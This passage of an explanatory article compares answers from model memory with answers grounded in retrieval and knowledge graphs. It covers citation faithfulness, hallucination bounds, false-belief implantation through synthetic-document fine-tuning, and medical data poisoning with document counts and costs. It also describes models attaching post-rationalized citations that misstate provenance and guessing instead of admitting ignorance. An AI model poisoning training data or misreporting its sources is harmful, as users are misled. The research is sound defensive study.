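# Grounding language model answers in knowledge graphs and cited sources, compared with answering from memory

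## Where a language model's answer can come from

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people routinely ask them for facts. The facts in an answer can come from two broad sources. The model can produce them from its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, without looking anything up. Or a surrounding program can fetch material when someone asks a question and give it to the model along with the question. The material may be prose, such as an encyclopedia article, or an entry in a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things.

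Where an answer comes from affects how it can go wrong, how much work it takes to correct, and what the reader needs to check. The question "Where was Marie Curie born?" is a convenient example because nobody disputes the answer (Warsaw), so we can focus on how a model reaches it.

### From the weights

Training starts with a huge collection of text, cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights so that the actual token becomes more probable. Then it moves on to the next position. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training pushes down the quantity

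$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that really follows.

Suppose one document contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." Training on this sentence makes "Warsaw" slightly more probable after "Marie Curie was born in". It does not store the fact under Curie's name or record which document it came from. The update changes parameters that also help to predict unrelated text, such as recipes and court rulings, and later updates change them again. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes the result as statistical associations between tokens, held in "black-box parameters". When someone later asks where Curie was born, the model computes $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$ just as it computed probabilities in training, and it answers "Warsaw"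 if that word is probable enough.

Each encounter with a fact during training raises the probability a model gives it a little, but part of that gain fades as the model trains on other text, according to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The gains still add up for a fact that appears on thousands of pages, as Curie's birthplace surely does, but may not for the birthplace of an obscure village doctor. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) stresses that a model can also reproduce sentences it trained on and still be unable to answer questions about the facts in them.

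The facts a model can produce from its weights, or parameters, are usually called its *parametric memory*. A test or use is *closed-book* when the model has no source to consult.

A model answering from memory can show the reader only its answer. If the reader asks for a source, the model generates one the same way it generates any other text, so the title will look plausible but may not belong to a real document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors.

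It is sometimes possible to search a model's training text for the wording of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The tool finds word-for-word matches in a few seconds, although the data for one of these models contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. They are right, because a phrase such as "was born in Warsaw" must occur on pages about many different people. Outsiders cannot search the training text of most commercial models, because the developers do not release it. A developer can also train a model to tag its answers with the part of the training data they draw on, as in *DebugLM* (2026), but ordinary next-token training does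 not produce such tags by itself.

If the answer "Paris" comes from the weights, there is no line to edit to change it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) observe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* that a model relying on its weights alone needs further training before its answers reflect changes in the world. That training also alters weights on which other answers depend.

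### From a retrieved passage

*Retrieval* means fetching passages or records when someone asks a question and giving them to the model. For text, a developer first splits documents into passages and indexes them for search. A search program called the *retriever* then ranks the passages for each question. The system puts the top few into the model's input with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them.

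For the Curie question, a good passage to retrieve would be from the question-and-answer page *Marie Curie* on the Nobel Prize website, which gives her birthplace as Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire. With that passage in its input, the model computes $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{passage})$ instead of $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$.

The model still predicts the next token with the same weights, which favoured "Warsaw" before the passage was added. The passage may shift the probabilities strongly, but it does not switch off parametric memory, and this causes many problems.

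This route stores the text itself, along with details such as its publisher and date, so the reader can open and read the source. An answer whose content comes from the retrieved source is a *grounded answer*. Correcting a mistake is also far easier than with weights, because someone can edit, replace or delete the passage and update the index, and the next search will use the new text. Lewis and colleagues describe such an index as both human-readable and human-writable. But if forty documents contain the same mistake in different wordings, someone has to find all of them.

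### From a triple

A knowledge graph would store the same fact as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). This is a *triple*, a fact in the form subject, relation, object. State Library Victoria (2025) gives the example "Paris", "is capital of", "France". The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a large set of triples forms a network. If people or vetted processes maintain the triples, the network is a *curated knowledge graph*. The best-known open one is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone can edit.

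Wikidata gives every item and every relation a number. Marie Curie is Q7186 and place of birth is P19, so a program can ask for her birthplace with a triple that has a blank in it:

`wd:Q7186 wdt:P19 ?item`

The notation comes from SPARQL, a query language for graphs. *Wikidata Query Service in Brief* (Stinson, 2018) uses this same item as an example, with the relation P101 (field of work), and the University of Edinburgh's *SPARQL Query Basics* uses P19 to fetch the birthplaces of a group of people. The database returns whatever fills the blank, here the number for Warsaw, and another lookup turns the number into a name.

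The lookup itself involves no prediction, since the database returns only triples that match the query. A language model can still introduce errors by turning the question into the wrong query or by misstating the result. Shared names are a common cause of wrong queries. Wikidata has one item called "Elvis Presley" for the singer and another for the album, and a well-formed query about the album will not return a birthplace.

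The reader can see the exact record behind the answer and, where an editor has supplied one, a reference to the publication it came from. But the reader loses context, such as the Nobel page's mention of the Russian Empire, which is missing from the bare triple. A program that then looks up which country Warsaw is in will get Poland, unless the query accounts for dates. Wikidata lets editors attach dates and other qualifications to a statement, but the query has to be written to retrieve them.

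A graph also holds only what its curators had a reason to enter. The record *Marie Curie* in Carnegie Hall's public graph gives her dates, a pointer to a numbered place record for her birthplace, and a link to Q7186 in Wikidata. It lists her occupation as "speaker". That is presumably a sensible entry for a concert hall's archive, but an answer to "What did Marie Curie do?" based on it would omit her scientific work.

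An editor corrects a wrong triple by changing one value, and every later query to that graph returns the new value. Wikidata editors can also mark a statement as deprecated instead of deleting it, which keeps a record of the error. They can also keep conflicting statements, each with its own reference.

### True, supported, and produced from the source

Suppose a system answers "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and cites a page. The sentence may be true, the page may support it, and the page may have led the model to write it. People tend to treat these as the same thing because all three hold when the system works well, but any one can hold without the others.

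*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test of whether cited material *P* supports a sentence *s*. The sentence is supported if an ordinary reader would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". It has to make sense by itself, so "she was born there" must become "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" before anyone can judge it. The source need not contain the claim word for word. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of an album. This supports a sentence about Harrison's age at the release, because the reader can subtract. The cited material can be paragraphs from web pages or part of a knowledge graph. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test, so a sentence can pass by faithfully repeating a source's mistake.

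An answer comes from a source if having that document in the input made a difference to what the model wrote. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. *Citation support* means that the source contains what the sentence claims, and *citation faithfulness* means that the source both supports the sentence and influenced the model to write it.

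In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Germany produces "Berlin" from its weights and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. The answer is right, but the cited document does not contain that fact, and the model did not use the document to produce the answer.

A cited source can also support an answer that is false and that the model did not take from the source. For example, a web page might wrongly give Curie's birthplace as Paris, and a model might have seen the same mistake often enough in training to answer "Paris" with or without the page. If the model cites the page, readers who check the citation will find the claim there.

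Finally, the source can cause an answer that is neither true nor supported. The Nobel Prize website's facts page, also titled *Marie Curie*, lists Warsaw as her birthplace and, one sentence later, describes her move to Paris to study. A model that would have answered "Warsaw" closed-book might take the wrong city from this passage and write that she was born in Paris. The passage caused the error but does not support the answer, so the citation is not faithful.

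The hardest case to notice is one where the answer is true and the citation supports it, but the model produced the answer from its weights and attached the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also describes citations that are correct but had no causal role in the answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) call a citation marker "a promise about provenance". Readers see no sign when a post-rationalized citation misstates where the answer came from.

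It hardly matters whether a model took Curie's birthplace from the cited page or from its weights, as long as the answer is true and the page supports it. The difference matters more when someone treats good citations as proof that the system follows its documents. If a hospital updates its dosage guidelines, a model that was answering from its weights may keep giving the old dose. Detecting this requires changing the documents and checking whether the answers change, because reading the citation cannot reveal it.

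The everyday word for these failures, *hallucination*, doesn't distinguish them well. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, so even a true statement can count as a hallucination. In the paper's own example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is missing from the source but may well be true. *Fabrication* is a narrower word, for specific content stated as fact that has no basis in the source or in the world.

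### Retrieval-augmented generation, and the choices it leaves

The name *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, comes from the 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, most of them then at Facebook AI Research. Programs that searched text for answers already existed, but many could only copy out a stretch of what they found. Lewis and colleagues joined a search component to BART, a language model with 400 million weights that could write freely, and gave it Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. They called the weights parametric memory and the index non-parametric memory. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

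$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ runs over the few best-ranked passages. The first factor is the retriever's estimate that passage $z$ is relevant, and the second is the probability of the answer when that passage sits in the model's input. Many later systems drop the sum and simply put all the passages into the input together.

The paper named two open problems: updating what a model can answer and providing provenance for its answers. Swapping the index solves much of the first. Provenance is harder because $p_\theta$ draws on both the retrieved passage and the weights. Lewis and colleagues noticed this when their model wrote about Hemingway. It seemed to need a retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and could then finish it from its weights.

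Someone building such a system today, or judging one, has these choices to settle:

1. How far to trust the memory of a model whose training text mixed fact, fiction and falsehood.
2. Whether to select or label that text by source, for those who train their own model. Everyone else inherits the developer's choice.
3. Which questions to leave to memory and which to look up.
4. Whether a curated knowledge graph covers the questions, and how to get from a question to the right triples.
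5. Whether to search text as passages or to build a *text-derived graph*, which a program, often itself a language model, extracts from the documents.
6. What the system should do when a source is wrong or contradicts the model's memory.
7. How to attach citations, and how to check that they are real, supportive and faithful.
8. Whether it helps to instruct the model to state only facts or to give references.
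9. Whether to ask for *abstention*, meaning that the model declines to answer when it is unsure, or to have the model check its own draft.

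## What training on a mix of fact, fiction and falsehood does to a model's answers

When a model answers wrongly from memory, the cause may be false or fictional training text. The web is full of hoaxes, novels, outdated advice and honest mistakes, and next-token training raises the probability of whatever the text contains, true or not. But a model can also get a fact wrong when every training document that mentioned it was right, because too few did. These errors need different remedies, because deleting false documents won't teach a model a birthday that appeared on one web page, and adding more text won't correct a popular myth if the new text repeats it.

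### Errors from error-free text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Misinformation is an unlikely cause, since nobody has a reason to spread false dates for a computer scientist's birthday.

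The paper argues mathematically that such errors would appear even if the training text contained no mistakes. *Pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text, teaches a model to match the probabilities of the language as a whole, including sentences missing from the training text. A model that does this well has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and some of that probability goes to false ones. A program could avoid stating falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting documents from an error-free collection, but it would be a bad language model.

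To find out how much, Kalai and colleagues turn writing into a yes-or-no problem. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Make up a test set, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors. Then use the language model to sort them, labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. For any such model,

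$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of the test set that it misclassifies. The term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their actual total probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes this gap small. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones, roughly twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

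Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the real date, but that date makes up half the test set by design, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. Since the model labels no date valid, $\delta = 0$. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

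For facts like these, which have no pattern to learn, Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published a simpler bound in 2024. The rate of false answers after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthday comes up only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule from 1953, uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. About 200 of another 1,000 birthday statements from the same source would therefore concern people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model that answers anyway will get about 199 of those 200 wrong, an error rate of about 20% across the 1,000 before counting any other kind of mistake.

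The bound concerns birthdays that never appear in the training text, and the 200 that appear once are used to estimate how many those are. The model may well get the 200 wrong too, because Chang and colleagues found that the gain from a single encounter with a fact fades as training continues. Those errors would push the real rate above the bound, as would false statements in the text.

This argument applies to arbitrary details about obscure people and things, not to famous facts. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles and three different years, all wrong. In principle, *post-training*, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant, could teach a model to say "I don't know" to such questions. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission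 of ignorance, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding a confidence target to the tests.

Errors about rare facts often change from one answer to the next, like the three birthdays, so repeating a question is an easy way to catch some of them. This works much less well for a falsehood the model has learned well.

### What is true and what sounds true

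The best-known test for learned falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and a model does well by not repeating them. Larger models of the time tended to do worse, perhaps because they had learned more of the false things people say.

That is now mostly of historical interest. Post-training has since become routine, and Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in particular. The questions have also been public for five years, so a good score today may show only that they were in the model's training data. But post-training starts from the pretrained model, so it still matters whether pretraining by itself pushes a model towards the truth or towards what sounds true.

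Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this on OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers publish snapshots from throughout training. Each prompt first showed the model a series of easy claims labelled true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is false and sounds false. The prompt then gave a claim whose truth didn't match how plausible it sounded. This was either one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or one of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The score depended on whether the model gave more probability to "True" or to "False".

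Scores rose and fell between snapshots instead of improving steadily, which suggests that pretraining did not steadily teach the models to track truth. On an arithmetic test in the same paper, the largest OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Across the test suite, larger models resisted the shallow pattern more often, but not reliably.

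A low score here doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. The easy examples fit both "say what is true" and "say what sounds true", so a model with ample information about frogs might still follow the wrong rule. This is only mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on closed-book answers, since an ordinary question doesn't specify which rule to follow either.

### Implanting false facts on purpose

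It is hard to trace a commercial model's mistake to particular documents, so researchers study learned falsehoods by training models on false claims they have chosen. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta. They taught it 24 false facts, one at a time, by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a much smaller body of text than its original training data.

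For each fact, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the fact was true, including causes and consequences. Another language model then came up with kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news stories, textbooks and academic papers, and wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents per fact, about 500 tokens each, for around $80. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained on the combined set.

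They chose facts at four levels of plausibility, and the level turned out to matter a great deal.

| Level | Example of a false fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold; the strictest internal test could not tell any of these from true facts |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; three of five passed the strictest internal test |
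| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Took hold in behaviour; the strictest test usually detected it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Took hold unevenly and often gave way under challenge |

Slocum and colleagues call what they measured "belief" and divide it into three parts. The first is *generality*, whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the altered model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one. Implanted facts carried over into such tasks, although less so when they were egregiously false.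 They also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

*Robustness* is whether the model holds to the fact when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. A four-turn argument with another model also usually failed to correct the altered model, which often argued back with details from the invented documents. More time to reason made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, changed its position in at most 10% of cases when given up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

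To test *internal representations*, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. Except for the most egregious falsehoods, the probe mostly classified implanted falsehoods as true and the facts those falsehoods replaced as false. For the stricter test in the table, they trained probes specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model that also had newly implanted true facts. A probe that succeeds may be responding to a quirk of the invented documents, so detecting a falsehood doesn't show that the model rejects it.

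Two other ways of changing a model's answers take less computing than training. A persuasive instruction in the prompt could get a model to use a false fact in its work, but this failed when the model had to scrutinise the fact. AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights directly, did poorly on almost every test.

The training could also leave a model inconsistent. The model with the altered law of gravity used the inverse-cube law when it solved physics problems, but correctly identified that law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text. Whether someone notices the falsehood therefore depends on the task they give the model.

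### Labels, reputations and fiction

Slocum and colleagues put a warning on every training document saying that it was false, and in another version listed exactly which claims were false. The warnings reduced how strongly the model absorbed the egregious falsehoods, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model easily identified the documents as untrustworthy.

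This is less strange because next-token training also rewards the model for predicting the text after the warning. A model could in principle learn that documents with this label contain such claims and keep that separate from its other answers, but the training doesn't force it to.

The apparent authority of a source also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to name real and respected institutions, then invented ones, then none, and training instilled the false facts equally well each time. Training worked better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim plainly. Paraphrases of the original description were enough to change answers to direct questions, but the false fact spread much further into related reasoning when the model was trained on many different kinds of documents.

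One kind of framing did keep the model from adopting the false fact. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that certain false statements were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model gave true answers again. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing how it usually answers.

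This is the closest their experiments come to fiction, but it is still not very close. Novels rarely open with an instruction to pretend. On the other hand, they have a recognisable style, and few of their false claims are repeated consistently across 40,000 documents, as the false boiling point was. Models probably keep Sherlock Holmes mostly separate from the real history of London policing, but none of these experiments tests that.

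### How much false text it takes

When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, the false facts usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), and egregious ones needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a flatter curve for 40 false facts in Qwen3-8B, which went along with a false fact 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The two studies used different models, facts and tests, so there is little point in looking for one threshold.

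Unlike those studies, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) supplied documents on both sides. It continued the training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on varying mixtures of true and false statements about 52 items. For instance, some statements gave the capital of France as Paris and others gave it as Marseille.

| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
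|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Many of the remaining answers matched neither version, and their number stayed about the same throughout. More false text made the models wrong more often but not noticeably more undecided. A model's preference could also hold steady for a long stretch of training and then suddenly flip.

The added text consisted entirely of statements about these items, so "10% false" means that one in ten statements on the subject is false. A web page about a popular myth can easily exceed that proportion, even though it makes up a negligible share of all the text on the web. When true and false statements were equally common, fewer than a third of answers were false, presumably because the models' earlier training already favoured the truth. Earlier training would not provide that advantage on a new or obscure topic.

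But familiarity alone did not protect a fact. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones. This is slightly at odds with the fragility of the inverse cube law, but the falsehoods are of different kinds. Marseille is a real French city, and calling it the capital doesn't contradict known physics, unlike the inverse cube law.

### When the answer and the decision come apart

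The studies so far mostly judge a model by its answers about a fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined what happens when something else depends on that fact. They trained eight models on up to 1,000 statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin". They also trained matched copies on the true capitals, with the same number of statements in the same positions.

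The models then played a guessing game. A simple program tries to pick a country's capital from eight cities on a board by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The model answers from memory without seeing the board. The questions are designed so that the program can still find the capital if one answer is wrong. The program always picks the city that best fits the answers, so any change in its choices comes from the model.

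The models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time on direct questions, but in the game its share of choices was only 1.7–14.4 percentage points higher than with matched copies trained truthfully. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, preferred the false answer on 99.4% of direct questions but led the program to it in 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% for its truthfully trained copy.

The false training still did other damage. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. When a model's answers partly fit Paris and partly fit Berlin, the program can choose Madrid.

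A model could also give the correct answer when asked directly and still fail to use the fact in the game. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements with false ones, then trained the models on the truth until they preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. These models scored 10.8% in the game, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the falsehoods, and received the same extra training, scored 88.4%. This result comes from three runs of one model. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, so the models kept most of their ability to use the fact.

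In the work of Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, false facts did spread into code and budget estimates. Their finding about variety suggests a reason for the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements from templates, while the implanted cake temperature came with thousands of documents that worked out its consequences. Repetition may be enough to change what a model recites, but changing how it reasons may take a detailed false account.

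Real misinformation is usually more like a story. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts, which made up 100 passages, or 1.76%, of the added text, then asked for summaries and briefings on the fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the figure 183, and others had 133, 13 or 18.

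They then varied the wording and the number separately. Passages with the correct count of 24 but the phrase "arrests for arson" still produced claims of arson arrests in 58.3% of responses, while passages with the false count of 183 and accurate legal wording produced none. Searching a model's answers for the known false number would therefore miss most of the problem.

### Medical misinformation, and a graph that screens for it

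All of these experiments start from pretrained models. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, instead trained models from scratch, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights. They used The Pile, a public collection of text that includes many medical papers, and replaced small parts of it with false medical articles. They then had the models continue phrases about drugs, operations and vaccines, and reviewed the results for potential harm.

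In the best-known result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001% of the text, or about 2,000 articles) with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. The increase is modest, and these models are tiny by current standards. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the corruption, which is more worrying for anyone choosing a model. A good score on medical exam questions is weak evidence that a model is reliable on a narrow topic where its training text was bad.

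Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer as triples.
2. A search program matches the terms in each triple to the nearest concepts in the graph, so that different names for a disease count as the same thing.
3. The screen looks for the claimed relation between those concepts, and flags the claim if the graph does not contain it.

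The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 85.7%.

The screen's success depended heavily on the choice of graph, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The main experiments used BIOS, which a program compiled from papers and abstracts in PubMed. After the researchers removed synonyms, it had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. They also tried UMLS, which the US National Institutes of Health maintains. UMLS links medical vocabularies well but stores few other relations, and has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, for example. It covered only about 11% of the true, harmless claims in their test, so a screen built on it would reject most correct answers.

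Even with a suitable graph, the screen only tests whether a statement agrees with the graph. It can't distinguish a fabrication from a true finding from last month that nobody has added yet, and it would pass a statement that repeats a mistake in the papers behind BIOS. Negative statements need separate treatment because graphs mostly store positive relations, so a correct statement such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" has no triple to match.

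### How far fine-tuning results carry over to pretraining

Fine-tuning on one false fact is much more concentrated than pretraining, and it leaves traces in the model. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts without precautions, those facts came up in answers where they were irrelevant. After training on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, one model mentioned the drug in response to a question about careers in healthcare policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing in unrelated text reduces this bias but also affects how strongly the false fact takes hold. Slocum and colleagues were more optimistic, and kept most of the implanted fact's effect after adding ordinary web pages and a special marker at the start of each false document.

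There are better reasons to think that fine-tuning experiments exaggerate the danger. In most of them, no true document contradicts the false ones during the added training, whereas in pretraining the model keeps seeing true pages. The false documents also come last, so no later training dilutes them. Developers follow pretraining with post-training, which reduces at least the common misconceptions.

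None of these is a dependable safeguard. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the countries in question, false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. They also cite work in which some effects of false training text survived both instruction tuning and preference training, two standard parts of post-training. Dilution may also protect less than expected. The million tokens of vaccine misinformation made up only one part in 100,000 of the text that Alber and colleagues used, but that amount is close to the 1 to 5 million tokens at which implanted facts began to take hold in fine-tuning. The two studies measure different things, so the comparison only hints that the number of false documents on a topic can matter even when they are a tiny share of the training text.

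False training text may do less broad damage than people sometimes claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals and another on truthful text, then tested them on MMLU, a large exam covering 57 subjects. The copy trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower than the original model. The truthfully trained copy lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two was within the range of chance. Anyone comparing the first copy only with the original would have blamed falsehood for a loss that came mostly from the extra training itself.

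## Selecting and labelling training text by source

Developers who train their own model can try to prevent some of these errors by changing the training text. They can leave documents out, repeat the ones they value, label each document with its source, or train a finished model further on text chosen for accuracy. Labels seem to help a model learn more from the same amount of text, but there is much less evidence that any of these methods helps it separate true claims from false ones.

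### Leaving text out

Nobody can check the facts in trillions of tokens, so developers filter text by features that a program can measure with little compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists the common methods: applying rules of thumb, deleting duplicates, keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia, and having a language model score each page for qualities such as educational value.

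*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes how FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of web pages, was filtered for educational value. The language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 410,000 pages from 0 to 5. The makers then trained a much simpler program to predict those ratings and kept only pages whose predicted score rounded to 3 or more. The ratings don't measure accuracy, so the filter might well keep a clear lesson on a discredited theory and might drop an accurate list of birthdays.

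Gao and colleagues compared a model of 1.6 billion weights trained on web text with one trained on the top 70% of such text, as ranked by a quality filter. With the filtered text, the average score on ten tests rose only from 55.7 to 56.0. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 37.8, while the score on a test of common sense fell from 64.8 to 62.9. The web text used for the first model had already been through the same filter once, so the comparison measures the effect of a second pass and provides little evidence about the first. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

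Developers also choose text source by source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the sources its developers considered and the number of *epochs* (passes through the text) for each. They left out the sources listed with zero epochs. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mix of general web pages (the largest part), science material, code, mathematics, and machine-written questions and answers. About 70% of the mix comes from collections that NVIDIA released, so Motif 3's developers inherited many of NVIDIA's choices about what to keep.

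A filter strict enough to remove every false sentence would remove most novels, and a model trained on the remaining text might not be able to name Sherlock Holmes's landlady. Encyclopedia articles about the novels would supply some of the missing knowledge. Some models already do badly on questions about fiction. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that reference texts supported 29.6% of its claims about people but only 13.6% of its claims about the plots of books and films.

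Opinion and propaganda are similar. The claim that vaccines cause autism is false, but many people have made it, and a model needs some record of that to explain the controversy or recognise the claim in a new form. None of these works compares a model trained with fiction and opinion to one trained without them, so how much a strict filter would weaken a model is still a guess.

### A marker on useful text

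In a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured the effect of useless text on a model's memory. They wrote short biographies of invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The facts were random, so a model could only learn them from the text, and Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how many bits of information it had stored per weight.

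Models stored about 2 bits per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed in biographies from a separate set of 100 million invented people, most of whom appeared at most once, so that the useful biographies made up only one eighth of the tokens. Training still presented each useful fact 100 times, so it took eight times as long.

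| Training text | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|
| Useful facts seen 100 times, with junk | up to 20-fold |
| Useful facts seen 300 times, with junk | 3-fold |
| Useful facts seen 1,000 times, with junk | 1.3-fold |
| Useful facts seen 100 times, with junk, and a marker on the useful text | 2-fold |
| Useful facts seen 300 times, with junk, and a marker on the useful text | none |

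The losses are relative to 100 exposures without junk. A model with 100 million weights would go from storing about 100 million bits to as few as 5 million, and the marker would bring this back to about 50 million.

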